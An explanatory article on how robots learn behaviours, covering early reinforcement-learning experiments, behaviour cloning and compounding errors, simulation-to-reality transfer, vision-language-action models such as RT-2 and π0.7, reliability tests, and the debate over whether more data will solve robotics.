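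The program learned from rewards. While looking for boxes, for example, it gained 3 points for moving forward and getting a near reading from the front sonars, and lost a point for moving forward without one. It usually chose the action with the best record, but one time in ten it moved at random to try something else.

A training run lasted 2,000 steps, so the robot could visit fewer than 1% of its possible states. The large number of states that troubled Ginsberg is therefore a problem for learning robots too. Mahadevan and Connell dealt with it by having the robot apply what it learned in one state to similar states. In one version, they merged neighbouring sonar bits, which cut the 18 bits to 9, and decided in advance which differences mattered by giving each bit a weight. Two states that differed in a single sonar bit counted as similar, but two that differed in whether the robot was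 touching something never did. In the other version, the program formed its own groups of similar states, but they had to tune several settings to get sensible groups.

Both versions steadily improved at finding boxes and did much better than random movement, but neither matched the hand-written program, even though that program also made a random move one time in ten. Across all three behaviours, Mahadevan and Connell judged the learned results close to the hand-written ones or better. Random movement did well at getting unstuck, since a robot that thrashes against a wall soon comes free. The experiment shows that a robot could learn simple reactions quickly, but gives little reason to think that learned reactions were better than hand-written ones.

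Learning had a clearer success in robot soccer, where more than 25 teams used Sony's robot dog, the Aibo, and faster walking was an advantage. In *Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Kohl and Stone (2004) started with a trot that their team had designed, with adjustable settings, and used a program to search for the settings that gave the fastest walk. All the training was done on real robots. It took about three hours, and people only had to change the batteries.

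Three teams' hand-tuned gaits reached 230, 245 and 254 mm/s in 2003, according to slides by Stone. The slides also list two earlier learned gaits, at 170 mm/s (1999) and 270 mm/s (2003), so learning had not always beaten hand-tuning. Kohl and Stone reported that their learned gait was significantly faster than various existing hand-coded gaits and was the fastest known for the Aibo. The second claim is less certain, because slides for their companion paper, *Machine Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion*, include another 2003 gait at 296 mm/s.

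Walking speed suits this kind of learning unusually well because it is a single number, it is easy to measure after each trial, and a slow trial does no harm.

### How much of the policy should be learned?

None of these robots learned its whole policy. In each case people had fixed a large part of it:

| Experiment | What people designed | What the robot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Walter's tortoise | All the movements and their original triggers | Whether a whistle also triggers one |
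| Maes and Brooks | The separate behaviours | When to use each behaviour |
| Mahadevan and Connell | The division into three behaviours, when each applies, which takes priority, and the rewards | Which of five actions to take in each state |
| Kohl and Stone | The form of the trot | Its numerical settings |

Mahadevan and Connell first had OBELIX try to learn the entire task as one behaviour, with a point for each step of successful pushing and nothing otherwise. The robot pushed a box on 27 or 35 of its 2,000 steps, depending on the version of the program. When they divided the task into three, it pushed a box on 65 or 72 steps, about twice as many. All these figures are low, partly, they thought, because boxes were hard to detect by sonar. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Robotics by Exploiting the Subsumption Architecture*, they explain that learning is slow when rewards are rare,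 and that giving each part of the task its own reward makes rewards more frequent.

This evidence comes from small robots and 1990s methods, so it does not show that learning a whole policy always works worse. Present-day vision-language-action models learn far more of the path from sensing to movement. But the premises don't require learning that much. An engineer who cannot write a rule for recognising a person can train a network to do that and still write the rule that stops the robot. Likewise, nobody can describe how to grasp a cup, but that is no reason to learn the arm's speed limit, which anyone can write down as a number.

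The case for learning in service is weaker still. Before it is sold, a robot can learn a skill that people cannot describe, as the Aibo's gait settings show. Once the search is over, the robot can use the same settings every day. Wear calls for later changes, but feedback, maintenance and tested updates can deal with much of it. Unforeseen situations are a weaker reason to keep learning than they seem, because learning from one prepares the robot only for the next, and the first person to step out from behind a door depends on what the robot can already do.

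## How does a robot learn a behaviour?

The learning robots of the 1990s adjusted a table of simple choices or a few numbers. Most learned policies today are neural networks. A *neural network* is a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called its settings. Engineers train these networks in two main ways. In *imitation learning*, people demonstrate a task, and a training program adjusts the network to reproduce their actions. In *reinforcement learning*, the robot tries actions, and an engineer's formula scores the results.

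### Copying demonstrations

A demonstrator usually steers the robot by remote control while a computer records what the sensors read and what the person commanded at each moment. This produces a long list of pairs, each made up of an observation o and an action a. The simplest kind of imitation learning, *behaviour cloning*, looks for settings that make the policy's action for each recorded observation as close as possible to the person's. A number called the loss measures how far off the policy is. One common loss is the average squared difference over all N pairs:

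loss = (1/N) × Σ (aᵢ − π(oᵢ))²

Here π(oᵢ) is the action that the policy gives for observation i. Suppose a person driving the two-wheeled robot past a box half a metre to its left set the right wheel to 0.15 m/s, but the half-trained policy gives 0.21. This pair adds 0.06² = 0.0036 to the sum. The training program works out whether slightly raising or lowering each setting would reduce the loss, changes each one a little in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times.

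Squared differences cause trouble when people do the same thing in different ways. If half the demonstrators steer 30 degrees left around a box and half steer 30 degrees right, the average that minimises the loss is straight ahead, into the box. Many policies therefore output a probability for each possible action instead of a single action. The loss, as Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, define the training goal, then amounts to:

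loss = −Σ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ)

π(aᵢ | oᵢ) is the probability that the policy gives to the person's actual action. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the loss and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3, so the program reduces the loss by raising the probability of whatever people did. The policy can then give a high probability to both steering left and steering right, and a low one to going straight ahead. The benefit may be smaller in practice than this example suggests, since Lazzati and colleagues found that the policies they trained rarely kept several distinct options.

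Neither formula contains a term for boxes, collisions or people. The policy avoids a box only because the demonstrators did.

### Small errors that grow

A robot that succeeds at 99% of its steps has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finishing a 100-step task, if each step succeeds independently and a single failure ruins the task. The chance rises to about 90% at 99.9% per step, and to about 99% at 99.99%.

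Even this calculation can be too optimistic for a cloned policy, because its mistakes are not independent. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that a policy's actions influence what it will sense next. Suppose the demonstrator always drove the wheeled robot down the middle of a corridor. Under the cloned policy, the robot drifts 20 cm toward a wall and gets sensor readings that appear in no demonstration. The policy was not trained on what to do there, so its next action is likely to be worse and may take the robot still farther from the middle.

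Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in familiar situations, and the task has T steps. In the worst case, it gets every step wrong after its first mistake. A first mistake at step 1 then leads to T mistakes, one at step 2 to T − 1, and so on, so the expected number is at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this is about 5 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no effect on later steps. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the number. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the looser limit T²ε, which also grows with the square of T, and note that some problems do get this bad. In many tasks, though, an expert who took over after a mistake could recover within a few steps. If the policy for such a task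 is also trained on its own mistakes, the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to T.

Their remedy, called DAgger, produces that kind of training data:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the data, train again on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

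Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where a crash does no harm. On a real robot, step 2 lets an unfinished policy make mistakes, so people have to stay out of the robot's reach or be ready to take control.

A robot's motor command can take any value in a range, so a policy cloned from a person's demonstrations almost never matches the person exactly and is slightly wrong at every step. If each step enlarged the deviation by 10%, an error of 1 mm would become 12 cm after 50 steps and nearly 14 m after 100. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially like this even in a machine that would settle down if left alone. The proof covers policies that vary smoothly and give one fixed action for each observation. For some unstable machines, no method that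 learns only from recorded demonstrations can prevent this growth. Sufficiently varied demonstrations do prevent it, because they include ways back from small errors. These are worst-case results about constructed systems, but they are a warning for dynamically stable robots such as humanoids.

Most large robot policies now use *action chunking*, which reduces the build-up of errors. The policy predicts the next k actions from one observation, instead of only the next one, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the policy computes a new chunk. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that fairly short chunks can stop errors from growing exponentially, provided the machine is stable on its own.

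Lazzati and colleagues tested why chunking works, using 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and then real robots. On the simulated tasks, a policy that computed a fresh action at every step, but from an old camera image, did as well as one that used chunks. People's actions were easiest to predict from the image ten steps earlier, which suggests that the demonstrators were reacting with a delay. In other settings, chunking had a further benefit because a policy trained on chunks behaves like several policies with different delays, whose errors partly cancel. Chunks and delayed images have the same drawback for someone near the robot, which moves for a while on information from before they stepped in.

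### Trial, error and reward

In reinforcement learning, nobody has to demonstrate the movement. After each step, a formula gives the robot a reward r, and training looks for the policy with the highest *discounted return*:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a walking robot acts 50 times a second and earns 1 point for each step it stays upright, with γ = 0.99. If it never falls, its return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If it falls after one second, its return is about 39.5. Training therefore favours actions that prevent a fall, even though the program contains no instructions for keeping balance.

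The discount also limits how far ahead consequences count in training. With these numbers, a reward or penalty ten seconds away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. If a household robot trained this way left a bucket at the top of the stairs and someone tripped over it a minute later, the penalty would count for almost nothing against leaving it there.

A robot that always repeated its best action so far would never find a better one, so it has to *explore*, as OBELIX did by occasionally moving at random. A modern policy usually outputs a range of likely commands for each joint and picks one at random. The training program makes a command more likely if it leads to a higher return than expected, and less likely if the return is lower. Over many trials, the ranges narrow around movements that work.

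Early in training, most of these movements are bad. A two-legged robot may fall thousands of times, and a real one would break long before it learned to walk. Sony's robot dog could learn its gait on real hardware because it started from a working trot and had only a few settings to adjust. For larger policies, engineers do most of the training in simulation, where falls do no damage and the computer can measure speeds and forces exactly. Simulation also provides far more practice. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), a study of a four-legged robot, describes training with 4,096 simulated environments at once on one graphics card. Even if each ran no faster than a real robot, an hour of training would provide about 170 days of experience.

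A walking robot's reward usually adds up several terms, such as those for matching a requested speed, using little energy and keeping the body level, each with a weight that sets how much it counts. *Sampling Strategies for Robust Universal Quadrupedal Locomotion Policies* (2025) notes that standard training often requires extensive adjustment of the reward to get natural, smooth movement. A policy can score well by doing something the engineer did not want, which is a safety problem.

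The two methods can also work together. The robot in *SENSE-STEP* (2026), a soft four-legged machine with suction cups on its feet, started with a cloned policy. Reinforcement learning in simulation then increased its walking speed by about 175%.

### From the simulator to the floor

Every simulator differs from the real world in some way. Its floor may grip better than a real floor, or its motors may respond instantly when real ones take 20 milliseconds. A policy trained only in simulation can come to depend on these differences and then fail on the real robot. Engineers call this mismatch the reality gap, which is a case of distribution shift.

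Engineers can make the simulator more accurate, or they can deliberately give each simulated robot slightly different physics, which they call *domain randomisation*. If the real robot weighs 12 kg, for instance, the simulated ones might weigh anything from 9.6 to 14.4 kg. A policy that does well across the whole range is more likely to do well on the real robot, because the real robot's properties probably lie within that range.

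The four-legged robot in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* needed both varied training conditions and a more realistic model of its motors. Its developers varied the robot's mass, the friction and bounciness of its feet, and its starting position and speed by between 5% and 20%. They also pushed its body at random moments and made the ground gradually higher and rougher as training went on. Before they added the motor model, they still had considerable trouble moving the policy to the real robot. Other teams vary more conditions. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) also lists gravity, motor strength, the size of the feet, and delays of up to 60 ms in the readings of the terrain ahead.

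Varying the simulator helps only with differences that the engineers thought to include. When the finished policy in *HuMBLE* (2026) first ran on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, the robot's ankles were too stiff. The developers had already varied the robot's masses, joint friction and other properties in simulation. To reduce the stiffness, they added random bumps to the simulated floor. Gat could correct Alfred's faulty wall-following by adding rules about sonar readings, but no line of code set the G1's ankle stiffness, so the developers had to change the training and find out whether the ankles improved.

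Newer work tries to learn how the simulation differs from the real machine. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) describes using real-world data to learn a model of a legged robot's motion, then adapting the robot's policy in that model, instead of relying on ranges fixed in advance.

### Vision-language-action models

Collecting separate demonstrations for every object in every kitchen would take far too long. Vision-language-action models avoid some of this work by starting from a *vision-language model*, a network already trained on images and text from the web to answer questions about pictures. Such a model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number.

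Google DeepMind's *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) showed that the same network could output movements if engineers wrote them as tokens. The engineers divided the range of each part of a movement into 256 equal bins. An action consisted of eight whole numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, one for how far it opened and one to signal that the task was over. If the gripper could move up to 10 cm left or right in one action, each bin would cover about 0.8 mm.

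The researchers continued the model's training on a mixture of web data and demonstrations that 13 robots had recorded over 17 months in an office kitchen. They kept the web data because training on both made the robot better at handling new situations than training on robot data alone. The robot could put an object next to a particular number or icon, although these did not appear in the robot demonstrations. It could not make kinds of movement that were missing from the robot data. The largest version, which had 55 billion parameters and ran on computers in a data centre, chose only one to three actions a second. A person walks about 0.5 to 1.4 m in the time each action took.

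The US start-up Physical Intelligence has built a series of faster models. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe one that controls a wheeled robot with two arms. Told to put the dishes in the sink, it works like this:

1. The model takes in images from four cameras, the instruction, the positions of the joints and grippers, the height of the torso and the speed of the base.
2. It writes a short subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate".
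3. From the subtask, the robot's state and three of the camera images, it produces a chunk of movement. Each step of the chunk has 18 or 19 numbers, which are target positions for the arms, grippers and torso and target speeds for the base.
4. Simple hand-written feedback loops drive the motors toward these targets, which change 50 times a second.

The model writes the subtask as text tokens, but a smaller attached network, the *action expert*, produces the movement by *flow matching*. In training, the program mixes a recorded chunk with random numbers, and the action expert learns to predict the difference between the two. In use, the action expert starts from random numbers and removes the randomness in ten steps. In a simplified example, the right target for one joint is 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1 and the random starting value is −0.4. The difference is 1.2, so each step adds 0.12. Each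 step updates the whole chunk, which is faster than writing it token by token. Because the starting numbers are random, the same images and instruction can lead to different movements.

The web and robot data come together in the loss:

loss = text error + α × movement error

In the first stage of training, α is 0 and the model learns everything as text, including captions, answers to questions, the locations of objects, subtasks and movements written as tokens. In the second stage, α is 10 and the action expert learns to produce movement directly.

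Only about 400 hours of the data, from around 100 homes, show wheeled robots doing household tasks. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as arms fixed to tables, robots in laboratories and the web. Black and colleagues left out one source at a time to see what each contributed. The model did significantly worse at household tasks without the data from other robots. Leaving out the web data made little difference to those tasks, but the model was significantly worse at handling kinds of object missing from the robot data. The web data therefore seem to help mainly with recognising what a word refers to, and the robot data mainly with learning how to move.

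π0.7, from April 2026, is the newest named model on Physical Intelligence's list of releases. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained it on failed attempts as well as good ones, and on recordings of earlier models, some of which had been through reinforcement learning. So that it would not simply copy the failures, they labelled the recordings with the time taken, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot had made a mistake. In use, the instructions always include a quality of 5 and no mistakes. This request makes movements like those in the best recordings more likely, but does not rule out a mistake.

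π0.7 predicts 50 steps at a time and carries out 15 or 25 of them before it uses a new prediction. At 50 steps a second, that takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, in which a person walks 42 or 70 cm. Ai and colleagues also ran the model on a pair of UR5e arms, which are heavier and take only 20 steps a second. Twenty-five steps then last 1.25 seconds, long enough for a person to walk 1.75 m. The feedback loops keep correcting the joints during that time, but only toward targets that the model chose from older images.

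### What people specify and what they can't read

Engineers still make many decisions about a learned policy, but few of these are decisions about what the robot should do in a given situation:

| Method | What people specify | What nobody can read from the code |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | The demonstrations, the loss, the sensors and the possible commands | What the robot will do where no demonstration applies |
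| Reinforcement learning | The reward and its weights, the discount, the simulator and how much it varies | Which movements the robot will use to earn the reward |
| Vision-language-action model | The mixture of data, the labels, the instruction, and how long the robot moves between predictions | How the model connects a word or an object to a movement |

People can still read some of the limits on a robot's learned behaviour. RT-2's engineers allowed the model to output only valid action tokens during robot tasks, so it could not command a movement beyond the outermost bin, whatever it had learned. An engineer can verify such a limit without understanding the network. π0.5 outputs its subtask in words, so an observer can check whether the model has selected picking up a plate or a knife. But the words do not show what path the arm will take, and Black and colleagues' feedback loops follow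 the model's targets without separate collision detection. If a target lies on the far side of someone's hand, no written rule in that control system stops the arm.

A behaviour is also hard to trace to its cause. With step-by-step spoken coaching, the robot model π0.7 loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, which its developers presented as a new combination of skills. They had found only two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some data from a public collection. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the public data a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to the supposedly new task. The developers concede that, with so much varied data, it is hard to be certain which tasks are new.

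The people who put a robot to work may know even less about its training. In October, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets other companies upload recordings from their own robots, use them to adjust the latest model, and run it over the internet. A company that does this chooses its own recordings and tasks, but someone else selected most of the data the model learned from.

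## What can learned robots do now, and how reliably?

Learned robots can now fold shirts, make espresso and tidy rooms they have never been in. In its developer's own tests, one leading model often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data, and 60% to 80% of the time on new ones. Researchers who ran more careful tests found that learning from many tasks helps, but they recorded much lower success on long household jobs. Even a robot with a high success rate can fail several times an hour if it repeats a task often.

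### What the developers report

Few people dispute that robots can learn to walk. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, agrees in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) that training in simulation works well for flying, walking and even backflips, though he doubts that data alone will soon produce general-purpose robots.

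In December 2025, Fortune reported from an industry conference that many robots still struggled with everyday tasks such as climbing stairs or picking up a glass of water. This was a general judgement rather than a count of trials, but a video of one successful backflip is no better evidence of reliability, because it doesn't show how many attempts failed.

Ai and colleagues report that Physical Intelligence's general model, π0.7, made espresso, folded laundry, built cardboard boxes, peeled vegetables and replaced a bin bag without extra training for any single task. The company had previously trained separate specialist models for several of these jobs. On box building and the harder laundry tasks, π0.7 completed more successful attempts per hour than the specialists. Its success rate was 60–80% on tasks it had not seen, or had not seen on that particular robot.

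Ai and colleagues also tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot received three to six instructions in a row for jobs such as tidying up or cleaning a spill. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than two earlier models. This score counts individual instructions rather than finished jobs. If a robot followed 90% of instructions and its mistakes were independent, it would get through three in a row 73% of the time and six in a row 53%.

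A learned robot may also ignore an instruction and do whatever was usual in its training. In the training recordings of table clearing, trash went into the trash bin and dishes into a separate bin. Ai and colleagues asked for trash in the dish bin and dishes in the trash bin. Earlier models did poorly at this, and π0.7 did much better. Its training included moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but not the reverse. To do the reverse, it needed a second network that generates pictures of how the scene should look a few moments later.

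A pair of the company's heavy UR5e arms running π0.7 folded shirts with 80% success, although the company had no recordings of these arms folding laundry. Ten experienced operators, who steered the same arms by remote control and had never folded a shirt with them, succeeded 80.6% of the time. The operators also got slightly further through the task on average, at 90.9% against 85.6%. This is good evidence that a skill can transfer from one robot to another, but weak evidence that the robot folds as well as a person, since people using their own hands would rarely fail one time in five.

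Other companies' claims often rest on demonstrations. Figure, a US company that makes humanoids, has shown its robots sorting packages for hours at a time and unloading a dishwasher. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots*, an outside assessment from autumn 2026, recommends viewing such demonstrations with strong skepticism and finds that the abilities of robot AI still seem very limited. Videos can also make robots look faster than they are, as in Physical Intelligence's October announcement, where a clip of one customer's robot plays at twice real speed. A demonstration shows that a robot can do a task, but viewers can't estimate how often it fails without knowing how many attempts it made and how often a person stepped in.

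### Tests with stronger designs

The Toyota Research Institute took more precautions when it tested its own robots. For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained networks on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including more than 500 tasks of their own. They then ran 1,800 trials on real robots, normally 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition. For each starting arrangement of objects, a tester ran every policy in random order without knowing which was which. The tester restored the arrangement between runs by matching the camera view to a reference picture.

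The researchers tested whether training on many tasks helps a robot do a particular one. They took a broadly trained network, trained it further on a single task, and compared it with a network trained only on that task. The broadly trained network did better overall, and its advantage was clearer in unfamiliar conditions. In simulation, it was clearly better on 3 of 16 tasks under the usual conditions and on 10 of 16 under changed conditions. It also needed less data. In setting a breakfast table, it did better with 15% of the demonstrations than the single-task network did with all of them. But without the further training, it was generally no better than the single-task network.

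These comparisons are more informative than the success rates. Barreiros and colleagues aimed for tasks hard enough that robots would succeed about half the time, because that shows differences between policies most clearly. Complete success was uncommon on long tasks such as fitting a bicycle's brake rotor or slicing an apple, although the broadly trained network always finished at least part of both.

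At least one of the failures would have been hard to predict. In a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the broadly trained network succeeded in only 33.5% of 200 runs, even after further training. In 89 of those runs, the robot never left its starting position. It no longer froze when the researchers changed the test conditions, although such changes usually made policies worse.

Fifty trials also leave a wide margin of error. If a robot succeeds in 40 of 50, its true success rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. A robot that never fails in 50 trials might still fail about once in 17 attempts. Scorers also make mistakes. A separate group at Toyota checked about a quarter of the real-world trials and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of those. An error of this size hardly matters if a robot succeeds half the time, but it would hide the difference between success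 rates of 98% and 99.9%.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) spread the testing across seven academic institutions. Evaluators made more than 600 pairwise comparisons of seven general-purpose policies on the same type of robot. The tasks and rooms were not standardised, so a developer could not tune a policy to one known test. Atreya and colleagues found that this method ranked the policies more accurately than conventional testing at a central site.

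RoboArena is more independent than a company's tests of its own model, although Karl Pertsch, one of its lead authors, also co-wrote the π0.7 paper. Its main result is a ranking, which doesn't show how often a policy succeeds, so the best of seven policies may still fail half the time.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge gives every team the same long household jobs, such as cooking a meal, in a simulator. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes the rules of this year's contest. The simulated robot has a wheeled base, two arms and three cameras. Teams get 200 human demonstrations of each of 100 activities, averaging just under six minutes each and totaling about 1,950 hours. The robot may take up to 1.5 times as long as people took on average. Its score is the fraction of the task's conditions that hold at the end, so a robot that meets three of four conditions scores 0.75 even if it fails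 the fourth by leaving the stove on.

*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives results for one system in three versions, each with 1,000 attempts:

| Version | Attempts that fully succeeded | Tasks with at least one success | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 27.2% | 70 of 100 | 0.46 |
| Several models | 40.6% | 80 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Complete system | 45.4% | 88 of 100 | 0.64 |

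The full system completed 88 of the tasks at least once but failed in more than half of all attempts. On those 88 tasks, it succeeded about half the time.

A year earlier, *Openpi Comet* (2025), an entry in the 2025 challenge, had completed 22 of 50 tasks and scored 0.25. The tasks in that contest averaged 6.6 minutes, according to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the winning entry. The two years' results are not strictly comparable, because the 2026 contest added 50 new tasks and shortened the time limit, and the figures in the table are the developers' own records from the public test cases. Even so, a rise from 0.25 to 0.64 under a tighter time limit suggests real progress, though it is uncertain how much of it would carry over to a real kitchen.

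### From success rates to hours of work

Someone who lives or works with a robot will care how long it runs between failures. Suppose a household robot attempts a job every two minutes and succeeds 90% of the time. It will fail three times an hour on average, or once every 20 minutes. To average only one failure in an eight-hour day, it would have to succeed about 99.6% of the time.

A faster robot needs an even higher success rate to work as long between failures. Goldberg says the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, work without supervision but drop a package a few times an hour and then need a person's help. Over four years they sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data, which is about 520 packages per hour of recording. If "a few" means three, the machines handle 99.4% of packages correctly but fail about every 20 minutes.

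Ambi's machines combine learned parts with conventional engineering, so their record doesn't show whether learned control is more or less reliable than programmed control. Toyota's study and RoboArena compare learned policies only with one another, so they don't show this either. A fair comparison is difficult because the two approaches are usually used for different tasks. As Goldberg notes, most industrial robots repeat tasks that hardly vary, such as welding, and learning has little to add there. A more useful experiment would run the same arm on the same mixed parcels under both kinds of control and measure the hours between failures.

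### Will more data be enough?

The largest robotics research conference ended in May 2025 with a debate on whether data will solve robotics. Goldberg moderated the debate, which was later published as *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025). MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* quotes the speakers' arguments.

Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, both of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued for training robots on data. Rus argued that equations work well in controlled settings but cannot describe jobs such as folding laundry or working safely beside a person on an assembly line. She said that "adaptation comes from data." Tedrake said that as a robot trains on demonstrations of more tasks, it begins to recover from its own mistakes in ways that engineers once had to program. His example was a two-armed robot that cores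 and slices apples of different sizes and firmness.

*Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a newsletter essay by a former sceptic who favoured planning and separate modules, predicts that data will "eventually" solve robotics. It gives much of the credit to cheaper equipment, because a complete four-arm kit for recording demonstrations now costs about as much as a single research arm once did.

Others expect robots to follow the path of language models. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* compares Google's RT-2, from July 2023, with GPT-3, the 2020 language model that first showed how much a single large network could do. About five years passed between GPT-3 and capable software agents, and at the same pace robots would reach a similar stage around 2028. But Goldberg objects that robots have nothing comparable to the enormous amount of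 text that already existed for training language models.

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need video paired with motor commands, and the largest such collection he knew of in August 2025 held about one year's worth, which people had recorded in a little under a year by operating robots remotely. He writes that at that rate, a general-purpose robot is 100,000 years away.

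He sees no easy way around the shortage. Simulation is unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can yet recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from it. He proposes putting robots to work now on narrow jobs such as sorting parcels, with conventional engineering to make them reliable enough to sell. The robots would collect data as they worked and could gradually learn related jobs.

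Goldberg also accepts that learning will eventually overtake engineering, so he and the data side disagree mostly about when that will happen. He repeated his argument in January 2026 in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026). The Robot Report contrasts his argument with the views of Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, who think humanoids could perform surgery or replace factory workers within a few years.

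The figure of 100,000 years depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that data collection will stay at its current pace. If the largest collection doubled every year, it would pass 100,000 years in about 17 years, or in five if it grew tenfold every year. The second is that robots need as much data as language models do. Vision-language-action models also learn from the web, so they may need far fewer robot recordings. The shirt-folding result shows that some movements carry over from one robot to another, which further reduces the data needed.

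Results since then support each side on different points. In Toyota's simulated tests, performance rose steadily as the researchers added training data, which favours Rus and Tedrake. But a single model in the BEHAVIOR Challenge finished only 27% of its attempts, even though people had demonstrated every activity 200 times. Its developers raised the figure to 45% with a more elaborate system, which suggests that design still matters alongside data. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) describes the entry that came second this year and argues that vision-language-action models often follow instructions poorly and misjudge space, partly because they have too little training data. The entry's developers switched to a world-action model, which also learns to generate images of the scene.

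Goldberg's idea of robots that collect their own data has also gained support. Ambi has 22 years of recordings, far more than the one-year collection, although they show only parcels and Goldberg has a stake in the company. In one comparison, Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 did worse on every task when trained without recordings of earlier models' own attempts. But Physical Intelligence got those recordings without first selling a hand-engineered robot, so the finding supports Goldberg's point about experience more than his point about engineering.

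The other speakers at the debate were less concerned with the amount of data. Leslie Kaelbling, also of MIT, warned that "without models, we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't", meaning mathematical models of how things behave. Aude Billard, of the Swiss university EPFL, expected that more data without an underlying structure would produce brittle robots. Animesh Garg, of Georgia Tech, preferred combining data with models, and described robots that learned only from raw data and struggled with unusual cases that a physics-based model could anticipate. The simulated robot that froze in front of a cup is a small example of the failure Kaelbling warned about. Raising the average success rate would not resolve her concern, because a robot can succeed more often and still fail without warning.

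### Can a robot learn dexterity without touch?

Rodney Brooks, who built the layered robots of the 1980s, thinks companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. His 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, criticizes Figure, Tesla and others for planning to train humanoids largely on videos of people using their hands.

Machine learning has succeeded at recognising speech, labelling images and generating text. In each case, Brooks argues, engineers first put the raw signal into a form that suited the task. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what a listener needs. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record, store and replay touch.

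People depend on touch to handle objects. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Brooks describes a film from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long. A video of her hands would not record the sensations that guided her movements.

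Brooks adds that robots may be learning the wrong thing. Most learned policies map current sensor readings to an action, whereas people often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Brooks has a financial stake too, since his company sells wheeled robots to warehouses and competes with humanoid makers for investment.

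His colleague Benjie Holson had similar doubts and devised a test. In September 2025, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* challenged builders to get their robots to do chores in five events: doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet work. Each event had bronze, silver and gold tasks. Holson thought that robots would need new techniques for much of this. In IEEE Spectrum, he judged that current robots were precise only to within 1–3 cm and that their operators had no usable sense of touch. He had expected home robots to be 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

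Within months, Physical Intelligence reported completing the gold task in three events and the silver task in the other two, where the gold task was physically impossible for its robot. It had collected less than nine hours of new data for most tasks. Holson had believed that spreading peanut butter would need force feedback and that handling keys would need a hand with many fingers, but the robot used only cameras and pincer grippers. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reproduces his response: "I was wrong on all those counts."

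This weakens Brooks's argument, because in his essay he endorsed Holson's criticisms and presented the tasks as examples of what humanoids could not do. π0.7 is further evidence against him, since it peels vegetables and folds shirts using camera images and joint positions. It also breaks a long job into subtasks, which is at least a simple form of the planning that Brooks found missing. The example of the woman with numbed fingertips is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because she did eventually light the match.

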